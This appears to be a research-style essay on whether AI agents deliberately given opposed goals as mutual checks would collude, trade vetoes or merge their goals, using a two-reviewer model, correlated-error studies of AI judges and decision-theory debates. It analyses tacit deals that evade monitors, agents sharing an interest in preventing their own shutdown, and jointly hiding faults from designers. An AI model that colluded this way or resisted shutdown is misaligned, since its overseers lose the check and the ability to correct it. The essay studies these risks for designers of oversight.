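# Whether AI agents built to disagree would bargain their disagreement away

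## Agents built to disagree, and the deals they could make

Engineered disagreement means deliberately giving AI agents opposed goals or roles so that each one checks the others. An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps, such as reading documents, running software, sending messages, and approving or refusing requests. The designers, meaning the people or institution that set the agents up, don't need to trust any single agent very much as long as another agent has a reason to object to its mistakes.

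Two agents with opposed goals may both prefer some bargain to a permanent stand-off. If they strike it, the designers lose the check that the disagreement was meant to provide, even though both agents are still in place.

Several proposals for systems of this kind appeared in 2026. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) start from a proof that nobody can guarantee that a sufficiently general AI system will always act in line with human values. They propose a mixed population of agents, in which one maximises overall welfare, another follows rules, another seeks truth and another seeks novelty, so that none of them comes to dominate. AI companies today each write one document setting out the values their models should have. *A Thousand AI Constitutions* proposes that each company write many such documents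 and train different AIs on them, partly to reduce risk. *AgentCity* (2026) divides power among three branches that constrain one another. AI agents decide what work gets done, with what budget and by when, software carries it out, and humans adjudicate and set the rules for evaluating the agents. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) also calls for AIs that reason in fundamentally different ways, though mainly because many similar models would narrow the range of ideas that science explores.

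### Why designers would want opposition

The idea is much older than AI. James Madison's *The Federalist 51* (1788), an essay defending the proposed US constitution, proposes a way to keep the branches of government separate when written rules alone are inadequate. (Alexander Hamilton also claimed authorship.) Each branch should have a will of its own, and its members should have both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others. Madison wrote, "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." The scheme doesn't require anyone to be virtuous, which makes it appealing to people who have to rely on AI systems without being able to confirm their aims. One large difference is that Madison could take politicians' ambition as given, whereas the designers of AI agents have to build it in.

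People quote the line about ambition more often than the precautions around it. Madison wanted the members of each branch to have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and not to depend on them for their pay. Since the legislature is the strongest branch in a republic, he divided it into two houses with different modes of election and as little connection as their common work allows. He also argued that in a large country with many interests and sects, a majority can seldom unite for an unjust purpose, because too many groups would have to agree. He was therefore already guarding against rival interests combining. A pair of AI reviewers has the rivalry but lacks this last protection, because each reviewer needs only one other to agree.

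*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) applies the same constitutional model to society as a whole. It treats AI as a fourth power beside the people, the state and private enterprise, and looks for checks among the four. Checks between AI agents are a narrower problem, but they become urgent once agents do the work that people used to do inside each institution.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, raises this worry. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or tell the press. Human staff don't always prevent coups. The report counts more than 200 successful ones between 1950 and 2010, some of which needed only a few battalions. But somebody had to persuade those battalions, whereas an AI workforce loyal to a single leader would need no persuading.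 The loyalty might also be secret, and AI systems that help to build their successors could pass it on.

Forethought recommends, among other remedies, buying military AI from several independent providers, spreading command over it so that no one person directs enough of it to stage a coup, and training AI systems to follow the law. These measures spread control without requiring the agents to want different things. Engineered disagreement goes further and is meant to recreate in an AI workforce the reluctance that human staff used to supply. A human bureaucracy contains thousands of people with separate careers and consciences, and it is hard to get them all to ignore wrongdoing. It is an open question whether this would be as hard with a few AI agents that can exchange messages in seconds.

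### What a second reviewer is worth

There is also a plain statistical case for a second reviewer, and it holds even when no agent is up to anything. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of bad projects. If their misses are independent, both miss the same bad project with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If they act as one, each missing exactly what the other misses, the figure is 10% and the second reviewer adds nothing. In general, when both have the miss rate p and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the chance that both miss is

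p² + ρ · p(1 − p),

which gives 1% at ρ = 0 and 10% at ρ = 1 for p = 0.1.

Current AI models' errors are far from independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had AI judges pick the better of two responses and compared the verdicts with trusted labels. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two reviewers each miss 10% of bad projects and their errors have that correlation, about 6% of bad projects get past both. Out of every hundred bad projects, the second reviewer catches about four of the ten that the first misses, while designers who assumed independence may have counted on nine.

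Evidence is mixed on whether buying the reviewers from different companies makes their errors less correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially more correlation between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Hossain and colleagues tested newer models and found almost no such effect among the leading ones. Those from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Both studies found that more accurate models share more of their errors. Pairing a leading model with a weaker one that anyone can download lowered the correlation to 0.07, but the weaker models were right only about two thirds of the time. A mixed group of eleven judges reached 91.5% accuracy by majority vote, a little below the 93.3% of the three leading models on their own.

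Adding more reviewers of the same sort does little to help either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items asking whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither. A hundred people had labelled each item. A standard formula converts n votes with correlation ρ into the equivalent number of independent ones, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). The observed correlation was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, the total can never exceed 1/ρ, about 2.6, however many judges are added. All nine models were wrong together on 51 items, where independence predicted fewer than one, and this clustering of errors is what matters for checks and balances. Many of these items were hard, and a third of them came from the group on which the human labellers disagreed most, so the error rates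 should not be assumed to hold for easier work.

None of these judges had opposed goals; they all tried to answer the same question. An agent rewarded for finding flaws might look where the others do not, but the two studies of judge panels did not test that. Opposed goals seem unlikely to solve the whole problem, because a new goal in the instructions would not change what the agents have in common. Törnberg (2026) points out in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that agents that are separate in name may share an underlying model, its training data and its systematic errors.

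A deal between the reviewers does more damage than a shared blind spot. The arithmetic above assumes that a reviewer blocks every bad project it recognises. Under a deal, a reviewer can see the flaw and approve the project anyway in return for something. The joint miss rate on the projects covered by the deal can then reach 100%, and the designers would have done better with one honest reviewer that misses a tenth of bad projects.

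### Growth, Caution and two bad projects

Suppose two AI agents review every project at a company. The designers score one agent, Growth, on output and the other, Caution, on accidents avoided. A project goes ahead only if both approve it. Project A is a new production line that would raise output a great deal but add some risk of accidents. Project B is a long programme of inspections and shutdowns that would improve safety but reduce output. Both are expensive, and the designers, who pay for them, would rather have neither.

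The theory represents how much each agent cares with a utility function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The numbers are as follows, with "no project passes" set at zero.

| What passes | Growth | Caution | Designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | +10 | −4 | −3 |
| B only | −4 | +10 | −3 |
| Both | +6 | +6 | −6 |

The last row adds the two rows above it, which assumes that neither project changes the value of the other. Each column has its own scale, so ten points for Growth may not be worth as much as ten points for Caution. The argument doesn't depend on comparing the two scales, only on each agent preferring 6 to 0.

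If each agent votes on each project by its own score, Caution vetoes A and Growth vetoes B, so neither project passes and everyone gets 0. This is good for the designers, because each project would have cost them 3, and it happens even though neither agent was scored on the designers' money. The mechanism from Madison's essay is working as intended. In bargaining theory, what each agent gets if they make no deal, here 0, is called the disagreement point.

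Suppose Caution approves A on condition that Growth approves B. Growth gains 10 from A and loses 4 from B, Caution gains 10 from B and loses 4 from A, and each ends up with 6. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one of the parties counted better off and none of them worse off. Passing both projects is a Pareto improvement on the stand-off if only the two agents are counted, but not if the designers are counted too, because they lose 6.

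Neither project could get through alone, because each would leave one agent 4 points worse off. Growth and Caution both gain only if they treat the two as a package. Economists call such benefits gains from trade, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* applies the idea to power struggles between agents with different values.

The deal harms the designers because they care about cost, which neither agent's score includes. If they cared only about output and accidents, and weighed the two scores equally, they would prefer the deal to the vetoes. So a deal between opposed agents harms the designers to the extent that the agents' goals together leave out something the designers value. Designers who knew exactly what was missing could add it to the scores, but they set the agents against each other largely because they don't know.

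### What counts as a deal

A deal here means any arrangement, spoken or not, by which opposed agents stop checking each other. The swap just described is a trade, in which each agent keeps its own goals and exchanges concessions, much as legislators swap votes on each other's bills.

The agents could also merge, replacing their separate goals, or themselves, with one agent or policy that pursues a weighted mix of the two sets of goals. An agent's bargaining weight is the share of influence its goals receive. If each side has half the weight, project A is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3 to the merged agent, and so is project B, so it approves both and nobody has to keep a promise. On internet forums, a merger weighted by each side's strength is called a value handshake.

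In *trade or merge?*, a mailing list post, Dai (2008) compared the choice between trading and merging to the one two companies face. Companies that trade have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but raises agency costs, which arise when the people running a firm serve themselves instead of its owners. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive for AIs than for companies.

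Some deals are tacit and need no offers. Growth might let a safety programme through one week, Caution might let a production line through the next, and both might carry on because neither is being blocked any more. Such a deal leaves no message for a monitor to read. Much of the literature on AI safety calls all of these deals collusion, meaning cooperation between agents that the designers did not want. Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* disputes the familiar objection that collusion would inevitably defeat any checks among very capable AI systems.

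Growth and Caution would have to find the package, agree to it and keep to it, and the deal could fail at any of these steps. Growth may not know what B is worth to Caution. If the vote on A is on Monday and the vote on B is on Friday, Growth will already have its 10 points when B comes up and will do better by breaking the deal and vetoing B, which leaves Caution at −4. A Caution agent that foresees this will not agree to A first. The designers could also try to prevent a deal by changing the scores, cutting the channel between the agents or monitoring the votes.

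All of this describes idealised agents with fixed preferences over outcomes and the skill to act on them. Current language models may not have stable utility functions. A model instructed to play Caution may rank the same two projects differently when the wording changes, or may abandon the role halfway through.

An experiment by Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues gives some idea of how loosely models can hold an assigned position. They told models to put human welfare, the environment, the economy or some arbitrary aim first, and had them debate ten ethical questions while contrarian participants tried to break up any consensus. Each debate ran to at most 50 comments. The commercial models seldom changed position, while the openly available ones often did, mostly after a contrarian model had spoken. The researchers count this variety as a source of resilience. It is less reassuring for designers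 who rely on a Caution agent, since an agent that another can talk out of its position doesn't need to be offered anything. The debaters also had no vetoes and nothing to gain, so their behaviour gives little evidence about whether they would have traded.

Törnberg notes that agents' responses to incentives remain poorly understood, and operators can copy, replace or reconfigure agents in ways that have no counterpart among people. Human bargains depend heavily on reputation and the expectation of meeting again. An agent that its operator may soon replace has less reputation and fewer future dealings to lose by breaking a deal, though two copies of one model might not need reputations to predict each other.

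## When opposed values leave room for a deal

Growth and Caution wanted opposite things on each project, but their goals for the two projects combined were different rather than opposite, so they had something to trade.

Designers who noticed this could rewrite the scores so that one agent always loses exactly what the other gains.

| What passes | Growth | Caution | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
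| A only | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| B only | −4 | +4 | 0 |
| Both | +6 | −6 | 0 |

Caution now vetoes the package as well as project A, because the package would leave it 6 points worse off. A lottery doesn't help either. Suppose the agents agree to pass A with probability p and B with probability q. Growth then expects 10p − 4q points and Caution expects −10p + 4q, so whenever one expects to gain, the other expects to lose the same amount. No lottery is therefore better for both agents than vetoing everything, which gives each of them 0 points.

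Game theorists call this a zero-sum game, or a constant-sum game if the two scores add up to some other fixed total. The units are a matter of convention, since halving all of Caution's numbers would leave its choices as they were. So two agents are exactly opposed when, for every outcome x,

u_C(x) = t − k · u_G(x),

where u_G and u_C are the utility functions of Growth and Caution, k is some positive number and t is any constant.

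Two agents can rank the outcomes in opposite order and still both gain from a deal. Suppose a safety budget can be low, medium or high, and that Growth values these at 10, 9 and 0 while Caution values them at 0, 9 and 10. If the agents would otherwise toss a coin between low and high, each has an expected value of 5, so both would rather agree on medium and get 9.

### A small mismatch is enough

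Very little has to go wrong for exact opposition to fail. Let Growth gain a from project A and lose b from project B, and let Caution lose c from A and gain d from B. If the agents pass A with probability p and B with probability q, both of them gain when ap > bq and dq > cp. Some choice of p and q meets both conditions exactly when

ad > bc.

In the original example ad is 100 and bc is 16, which leaves plenty of room for a deal. With exact opposites both products are 40, which leaves none. But if the designers misjudge one number slightly, and B is worth 5 points to Caution instead of 4, ad rises to 50. The agents can then agree to pass B for certain and A with probability 0.45. Growth expects to gain 4.5 − 4 = 0.5 points, and Caution expects to gain 5 − 4.5 = 0.5. These gains are tiny, but the designers lose 3 points on every project that passes, so they expect to lose 4.35.

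An error in the other direction does no harm if neither project goes ahead without a deal. If B were worth only 3 points to Caution, ad would be 30, and no mixture would help both agents even though they are not exactly opposed. But if both projects went ahead unless the agents cancelled them, the same two agents would both gain by agreeing to cancel B for certain and A about a third of the time. Reviewers who meet over hundreds of projects also need only one pair of projects with ad greater than bc to make a deal possible.

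### Where the gains come from

The most familiar source of room for a deal is a difference in priorities. The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay on compromise describes a hypothetical race between deep ecologists, who want to preserve ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering of wild animals even if most habitats disappear. Each side has an equal chance of controlling the first AI with general human-level abilities, and the winner can impose its values on the future. If victory is worth 100 to each side and defeat 0, each expects 50. But the ecologists care more about the variety of species and about large animals than about the number of termites. The welfarists could therefore remove 60% of the suffering animals, choosing those the ecologists would miss least, and keep some of every species. If each side values that arrangement at more than 50, say 60, both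 prefer it to the race.

A stand-off may also leave both agents worse off in itself. Take the exactly opposed scores in the table above, and suppose that arguing the two projects through to a veto uses time and computing power worth 1 point to each agent. Both then end up at −1, so they both want a short dispute even though they remain exactly opposed about the projects. They could agree at the start to drop both projects, which gives each of them 0 and suits the designers too. But they could equally agree to pass B for certain and A with probability 0.4, which also gives each of them 0 but leaves the designers 4.2 points worse off.

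War has the same structure. Brian Tomasik, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, draws on the political scientist James Fearon's argument that two states with perfect information should always prefer a settlement to fighting, since the settlement can give each side what it would expect to win and spare both the damage. Yet states do go to war, and bull seals injure each other over harems they could have divided. In 2008 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that charities on opposite sides of the gun control debate divert offsetting parts of their budgets to a cause they agree on. Tomasik knew of no organisation that arranges this. Perhaps each side overrates its own effectiveness, or won't admit that the other side is more effective. So the fact that both sides would gain from a deal is poor evidence that they will make one.

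Risk-averse agents can gain from a deal even when they compete for a fixed amount of the same resource. An agent with diminishing returns gains less from each extra unit than from the last. If it values a share s at √s, a certain half is worth about 0.71 and an even chance of everything is worth only 0.5, so two such agents would rather split than gamble. An agent with increasing returns would rather gamble. If it values a share at s², half is worth only 0.25 and the gamble is still worth 0.5. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. Even two of them could gain from a deal if fighting does damage, because they could draw lots for the whole resource instead of fighting.

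Some agents may be unwilling to trade away certain things. Offering people money to give up a sacred value tends to make them less willing to compromise, although they will sometimes concede one sacred value in exchange for another. A Caution agent that put preventing one kind of accident above everything else would resist trading on that point, but it could still trade on other matters.

The last source should worry designers most because it doesn't depend on the projects. Growth and Caution may both score better with more computing power, a larger budget or wider permissions, so each has a reason to support the other's requests. They may also both score better if nobody switches them off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that can influence whether someone presses an off button. Suppose an agent's preferences are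 transitive (if it prefers x to y and y to z, it prefers x to z) and don't depend on which options happen to be available. If the agent also meets a few more conditions of this kind and plans by reasoning backwards from its final choice, it will try to cause or prevent the button press, depending on which result it prefers. Many agents plausibly expect to achieve more of what they value while running, so they will try to prevent their shutdown.

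Exact opposition would help here if it covered every outcome. If Caution's utility is the reverse of Growth's even when someone switches both agents off, a shutdown that is bad for Growth is good for Caution, so they can't have a common interest in preventing it. But if designers score the agents against each other only on projects, the two could disagree about every production line and still both want to hide a fault that would get the whole review system shut down.

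### Two agents that each want everything

In 2022 Drexler published a post arguing that designers can prevent collusion among highly capable AI systems, and a long exchange followed in the comments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, thought it hubris to imagine that people could get twenty systems much smarter than themselves to betray each other when all twenty would do better by cooperating. He allowed that if someone could make exactly two AIs with exactly opposite utility functions, at least one of them might have a reason not to collude. But he thought making them would take far more control over an AI's goals than current training methods give.

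Another participant replied that agents would be opposed even if nobody built them to be. They argued that two agents that each want to rebuild the universe in their own way are playing a zero-sum game, because only one can have the universe, and that any alliance between them would last only until one could overpower the other.

A third participant answered by listing the possible outcomes.

| Outcome | First agent | Second agent | Sum |
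|---|---|---|---|
| First agent gets the universe | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second agent gets the universe | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither gets it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With only the first two rows, the game would be constant-sum. The third row rules this out, whatever units we use. The first two rows require t and k to both be 1 in the formula for exact opposition. The second agent would then have to get 1 when neither agent gets the universe, but it gets 0.

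That row matters because it gives the agents an outcome they both want to avoid. Suppose open conflict destroys both with probability z, and otherwise each is equally likely to win. Each then expects (1 − z)/2 from fighting and 1/2 from a fair coin toss for the universe, so each gains z/2 by choosing the coin toss. Before they toss the coin, both would also prefer to remove any third party that might switch them off. Agents in a true constant-sum game would not share this preference, since whatever makes one worse off makes the other better off.

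The defender of the zero-sum view conceded that this was technically right for that set-up, but thought mutual destruction so unlikely that in the long run only the first two outcomes matter. But a small z only makes the agents' gain from bargaining small. They would have nothing to bargain over only if z were exactly zero and no resources were lost in the fight. The defender had a stronger point about who bargains with whom. The arithmetic doesn't make two AIs natural allies against people, and one of them might do better by siding with people against the other. In the case of the two reviewers, designers might outbid Growth by offering Caution a cheaper version of the inspection programme.

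### A committee with two vetoes

Growth and Caution each have only a veto, and they aren't competing for a prize. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that members of such committees have an incentive to sign away their vetoes.

Wentworth had taken the opposite view four years earlier. A committee in which every member must approve any change never pays to end up back where it started, so nobody can drain it of money. It also has no single utility function, because for some pairs of outcomes it won't switch from either one to the other. This seemed to make committees a good model for systems such as financial markets, which are hard to exploit yet don't seem to maximise any one thing. Wentworth credits Nate Soares with the counterargument that the earlier model let members trade goods but not sign contracts.

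Their example is two people, John and David, who have to share a pizza and value the toppings as follows.

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Now and then someone offers to replace John and David's pizza with another, chosen at random, and they accept only if both prefer it. They will always give up cheese and always accept sausage. They will also trade mushroom for pepperoni. But John vetoes trading mushroom or pepperoni for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for either of them.

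The pair therefore has no preference between anchovy and mushroom, or between anchovy and pepperoni. This differs from indifference. If the pair valued anchovy the same as mushroom and the same as pepperoni, it would have to value mushroom and pepperoni the same, but it prefers pepperoni. Decision theorists call preferences with such gaps incomplete.

Before any offers arrive, John and David could sign a contract in which John agrees not to veto a move from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees not to veto a move from anchovy to pepperoni. The committee would then have complete preferences, ranking all five toppings from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

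Whether both members gain depends on the numbers. Suppose they start with cheese and get three offers, each equally likely to be any of the four toppings they don't have. There are 64 equally likely sequences of offers, and the pizza they end up with is distributed like this:

| Final pizza, out of 64 | Vetoes kept | Both waive | John waives, David waives with probability 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 4 | 1 | 1 |
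| Pepperoni | 14 | 19 | 17 |
| Anchovy | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Sausage | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| David's average score | 3.23 | 3.25 | 3.28 |
| John's average score | 3.23 | 3.34 | 3.28 |

If both waive outright, John does well but David barely gains, because David loses anchovy more often. If David valued anchovy above 3.5, the outright waiver would leave David worse off than no contract.

Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. When the two members sign, they draw a random number to decide whether David's waiver takes effect. They set the probability, two thirds in this example, so that anchovy turns up exactly as often as before. The only change from the stand-off is that three of the 64 outcomes switch from mushroom to pepperoni. Both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so both gain, whatever exact numbers they attach to the toppings. They need to know only each other's rankings and how often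 each offer will come.

With their original scores, the two reviewers fit this pattern closely when projects come up one at a time. "Neither project" corresponds to mushroom, "both projects" to pepperoni and "A only" to anchovy. Caution, like John, ranks "both" first, then "neither", then "A only". Growth, like David, ranks "A only" first, then "both", then "neither". Caution blocks the step from "neither" to "A only", and Growth would block the step from "A only" to "both". The pair therefore stays at "neither", even though each agent ranks "both" higher.

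### Does the committee become a single agent?

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a committee that keeps signing contracts for as long as they help will end up behaving like a single utility maximiser. A committee's preferences are strongly incomplete if it prefers some outcome y to another outcome x and ranks a third outcome neither above nor below either of them. Such preferences are unstable, because a randomised contract like the one above can replace some occurrences of x with y and leave the third outcome as frequent as before, which gives the members a reason to change them. Once no such trio remains, one can sort the outcomes into groups, rank the groups in a single order and number them in that order, which gives a utility function.

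If it holds, this result would be serious for engineered disagreement, because it applies to exactly the arrangement designers rely on, in which several agents each have a veto. The post presents it as an intuitive argument and doesn't claim full rigour, and several people have criticised it.

Thornley proposed using incomplete preferences as a safety measure. The idea is that an agent with no preference between being switched off earlier and later would not spend resources on influencing the off button. If agents tend to complete their preferences, the measure fails. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) rejected a popular argument that capable agents must maximise expected utility, their average utility weighted by probability. According to this argument, theorems show that any other agent is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off than another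 available strategy would. Thornley went through the theorems people cite and found that none states this. The best known, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, establishes only that one can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. Completeness is one of those axioms, so the theorem gives no reason to accept it.

The usual argument for such an axiom is a money pump, a situation in which an otherwise rational agent that violates the axiom ends up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face (Gustafsson, *Money-Pump Arguments*, 2022). The pizza contract relies on the related idea that a committee with gaps in its preferences misses gains it could have had.

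Thornley replies to Wentworth and Lorell that the committee misses gains because of how it judges trades, not because of the gaps. It considers each offer by itself and turns down any that either member ranks below what the committee already has. Thornley calls this a myopic veto rule and proposes that the agent compare whole sequences of trades instead. The agent rules out any sequence if another available one is at least as good on every utility function and better on at least one, then picks arbitrarily among the rest. Suppose a committee holding mushroom knows that it can get pepperoni only by accepting anchovy first. Under Thornley's rule it won't stay with mushroom, since the two trades together lead to something both members prefer. It needs no contract, and it still has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

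Thornley objects that an agent that looks ahead can avoid the loss without completing its preferences, while one that doesn't look ahead never learns what it missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change. The pressure towards completeness then comes only from outside, for example from a far-sighted designer or a training process that adjusts short-sighted agents' preferences. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their members are oddly short-sighted when trading and far-sighted when signing, and suggest that designers, evolution or training could supply the foresight.

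Wentworth also replied that agents seldom know in advance which trades will come up. Thornley answered that they can treat an uncertain sequence as a lottery and apply the same rule to it. For the reviewers, suppose that B will come up after A with probability r, and that Growth will approve B if it does. Approving A then gives Caution 6r − 4(1 − r) points on average, which is positive only if r is above 0.4. Only then does Thornley's rule exclude the stand-off.

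This defence does little for the designers of a two-reviewer system. It shows that a committee can keep incomplete preferences without passing up a better outcome, but the committee does this by giving up the stand-off. If Growth and Caution jointly followed Thornley's rule and could foresee both projects, they would never veto both, because passing both is better for each of them than passing neither. The pair's preferences would still have a stable gap between "A only" and "both", but that doesn't help designers who wanted neither project to pass.

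The economist Sami Petersen formalised the defence. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Under the proposed rule, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable to it now and chooses any that no other plan in that group beat at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule is invulnerable even if its preferences are incomplete, including under uncertainty. In a talk, Petersen (2024) added that more standard rules do not guarantee this kind of consistency over time. Petersen's paper *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom* is forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*.

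Another worry is that an agent that keeps resolving ties between options it can't compare might gradually come to act as if it had complete preferences. Petersen calls this trammelling and finds that it is limited. It doesn't happen if no unforeseen options appear, though this conclusion rests on a conceptual argument, not a theorem. If unforeseen options do appear, some options can drop out, but at least one survives from each class of mutually comparable options, and the choice between the survivors stays arbitrary. For example, if an agent can compare hay with hay and water with water but never hay with water, the best hay and the best water both remain acceptable however many choices it faces. The analysis leaves out cases that combine unforeseen options with chance events.

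Wentworth objected in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that the rule only moves the problem to the start, because once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour the plan, and safety depends on how it behaves. Petersen replied that picking one option today doesn't reveal a preference for it, because the same agent might pick the other tomorrow. The two agreed that a useful agent that is safe to switch off would have to show a gap in its actual choices. They left open whether Petersen's rule, combined with the rest of Thornley's proposal, would produce one.

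They also disagreed about whether it matters how many agents there are. Wentworth pictured Thornley's proposal as two subagents inside one system, one that wants someone to press the off button and another that wants nobody to. The two might trade, so that the system sometimes arranges for someone to press the button and sometimes prevents it. Petersen answered that the theorems concern a single agent with a single incomplete set of preferences, and that building a group out of several agents is a different project. Petersen thought collusion between the subagents looked like "the major initial hurdle" for that project. Another commenter doubted that the distinction offers much protection, because a single agent might notice that its preferences split into parts and trade the parts off against each other.

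Engineered disagreement is the less protected case, because Growth and Caution each have complete preferences and the gap exists only in what they will jointly approve. The gap consists of two vetoes, and each agent can trade its veto for something it wants more. Petersen's results don't count against such a trade, because neither agent has to change its preferences to make it.

Separate agents face obstacles that a single agent planning for itself doesn't. Wentworth and Lorell's argument assumes that both members expect the same offers. The two-thirds probability in the pizza contract is right only if the toppings come up equally often. If David expects many more chances to move to pepperoni than John does, there may be no probability that both find attractive. They also note that differing beliefs allow bets and insurance, which might make a bargain possible again.

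They also allow that bargaining may break down. John and David both gain from either contract in the table, but John does better with the outright waiver and David with the randomised one. If both hold out for their preferred contracts, they keep their vetoes and eat more mushroom pizza than either would like. Growth and Caution could similarly get stuck over whose project goes through in full, and the designers would keep their check for as long as the bargaining lasted.

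## Merging two sets of goals into one

A trade settles only the projects it covers. Growth and Caution review hundreds of projects, so they would have to bargain again over each new package. In the 2008 post on trading and merging, Dai suggested that two AIs could avoid this repeated bargaining by building a third AI that tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, and handing over all their information and assets to it. They would have to check only once, while building it, that it will pursue the agreed average.

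An AI that wanted exactly what the merger agreement specifies would need no further supervision, so it would avoid the agency costs of a merged company. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a single agent.

Dai also considered minds that can't build a joint successor but can rewrite themselves. Each could adopt the same combined utility function, which would work just as well if someone, perhaps a trusted third party, could verify and enforce the agreement. But the merging might stop when only two groups remain, because no third party would be left. Two reviewers start out in that position, and the only third party available to them is the designers, who would lose from the deal.

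The best-known illustration of the idea comes from the blogger Scott Alexander's *The Hour I First Believed*, a post about superintelligences, or AIs far more capable than people. Suppose people build one that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, while aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants thumbtacks. When the two meet they could fight, but each might lose everything, and even the winner might end up too weak to resist a third party. The loser might also do something desperate to ruin the prize. If both can work out beforehand that the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning, they can avoid the war by each replacing its own programming with that of a successor that wants paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

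Alexander argued that this value handshake beats a treaty that gives each side its own territory. If some materials are better for paperclips and others for thumbtacks, the successor can use each for what it suits, without trading across a border. A third party that threatened the two AIs would also face a single opponent. For the reviewers, that third party would be the designers, who could no longer set one agent against the other.

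Alexander published the post on April Fools' Day, but Issawiki's page about it, *The Hour I First Believed*, treats it as serious. According to the page, some superintelligences might not join such agreements, because an AI's original way of making decisions may shape all its later versions. The page also suggests that two AIs might make a handshake only with each other, which is the case that should worry designers.

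### Why a weighted sum

The case for a weighted sum over other mixtures rests on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set it out with three assumptions. Each individual must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and so maximise expected utility. The same must hold for whoever decides on the individuals' behalf, which for Harsanyi was society and here is the merged agent. Finally, the merged agent must respect unanimity. If both individuals are indifferent between two options, so is the merged agent, and if one of them prefers an option and the other doesn't mind or agrees, the merged agent prefers it too. It follows that the merged agent's utility function is

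U = a · u_G + c · u_C + b,

where a and c are positive numbers and b is any constant. Dropping b and dividing by a + c changes none of its decisions, so we can write

U = w · u_G + (1 − w) · u_C,

where w is Growth's bargaining weight.

The signs of the weights depend on the exact unanimity condition, as Pivato explains in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. If the merged agent only has to be indifferent when every individual is, the weights can be negative, so an agent that wanted accidents to happen could qualify. The stronger condition above makes the weights positive. They are also unique, apart from a common scaling factor, if each individual cares about some choice that leaves everyone else indifferent. The two reviewers meet this condition. For example, passing A for certain and B with probability 0.4 gives Caution 0, the same as the stand-off, but gives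 Growth 8.4.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) uses a geometric argument to show where the weights come from. Each outcome is a point, with Growth's score on the horizontal axis and Caution's on the vertical. The four outcomes of the two-project example are the corners of a parallelogram, and lotteries between them fill in the rest. A point lies on the upper right boundary if no change from it can help one agent without hurting the other. Some straight line through that point has the whole figure on one side, and the slope of this line gives the weights. "Both projects" is a corner, so lines with many slopes touch the figure there, and many weights lead to the same decision.

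Project A is worth 10w − 4(1 − w) = 14w − 4 to the merged agent, so it approves the project if w is above 2/7. Project B is worth −4w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 14w, so the merged agent approves it if w is below 5/7.

| Growth's weight | What passes | Growth | Caution | Designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/7 | B only | −4 | +10 | −3 |
| Between 2/7 and 5/7 | Both | +6 | +6 | −6 |
| Above 5/7 | A only | +10 | −4 | −3 |

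Growth wouldn't agree to the first row, and Caution wouldn't agree to the last, because its veto already guarantees it 0. That leaves the middle row, which is the worst for the designers, who would lose less if one agent took over the other.

Agents with exactly opposed goals can't gain from merging, just as they can't gain from trading. If Caution's scores are Growth's with the signs reversed, the formula becomes U = (2w − 1) · u_G. The merged agent then behaves just like Growth if w is above one half and just like Caution if w is below one half. If w is exactly one half, it has no preferences.

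Even equal weights aren't neutral, because their effect depends on the units of the scores. If the designers double all of Caution's scores, Caution behaves as before, but the merged agent now approves A only if w is above 4/9. At a weight of 0.4, it used to approve both projects and now approves only B. Mongin and Pivato raise this difficulty for Harsanyi's theorem, and note that Harsanyi at first accepted that different observers would weight people differently.

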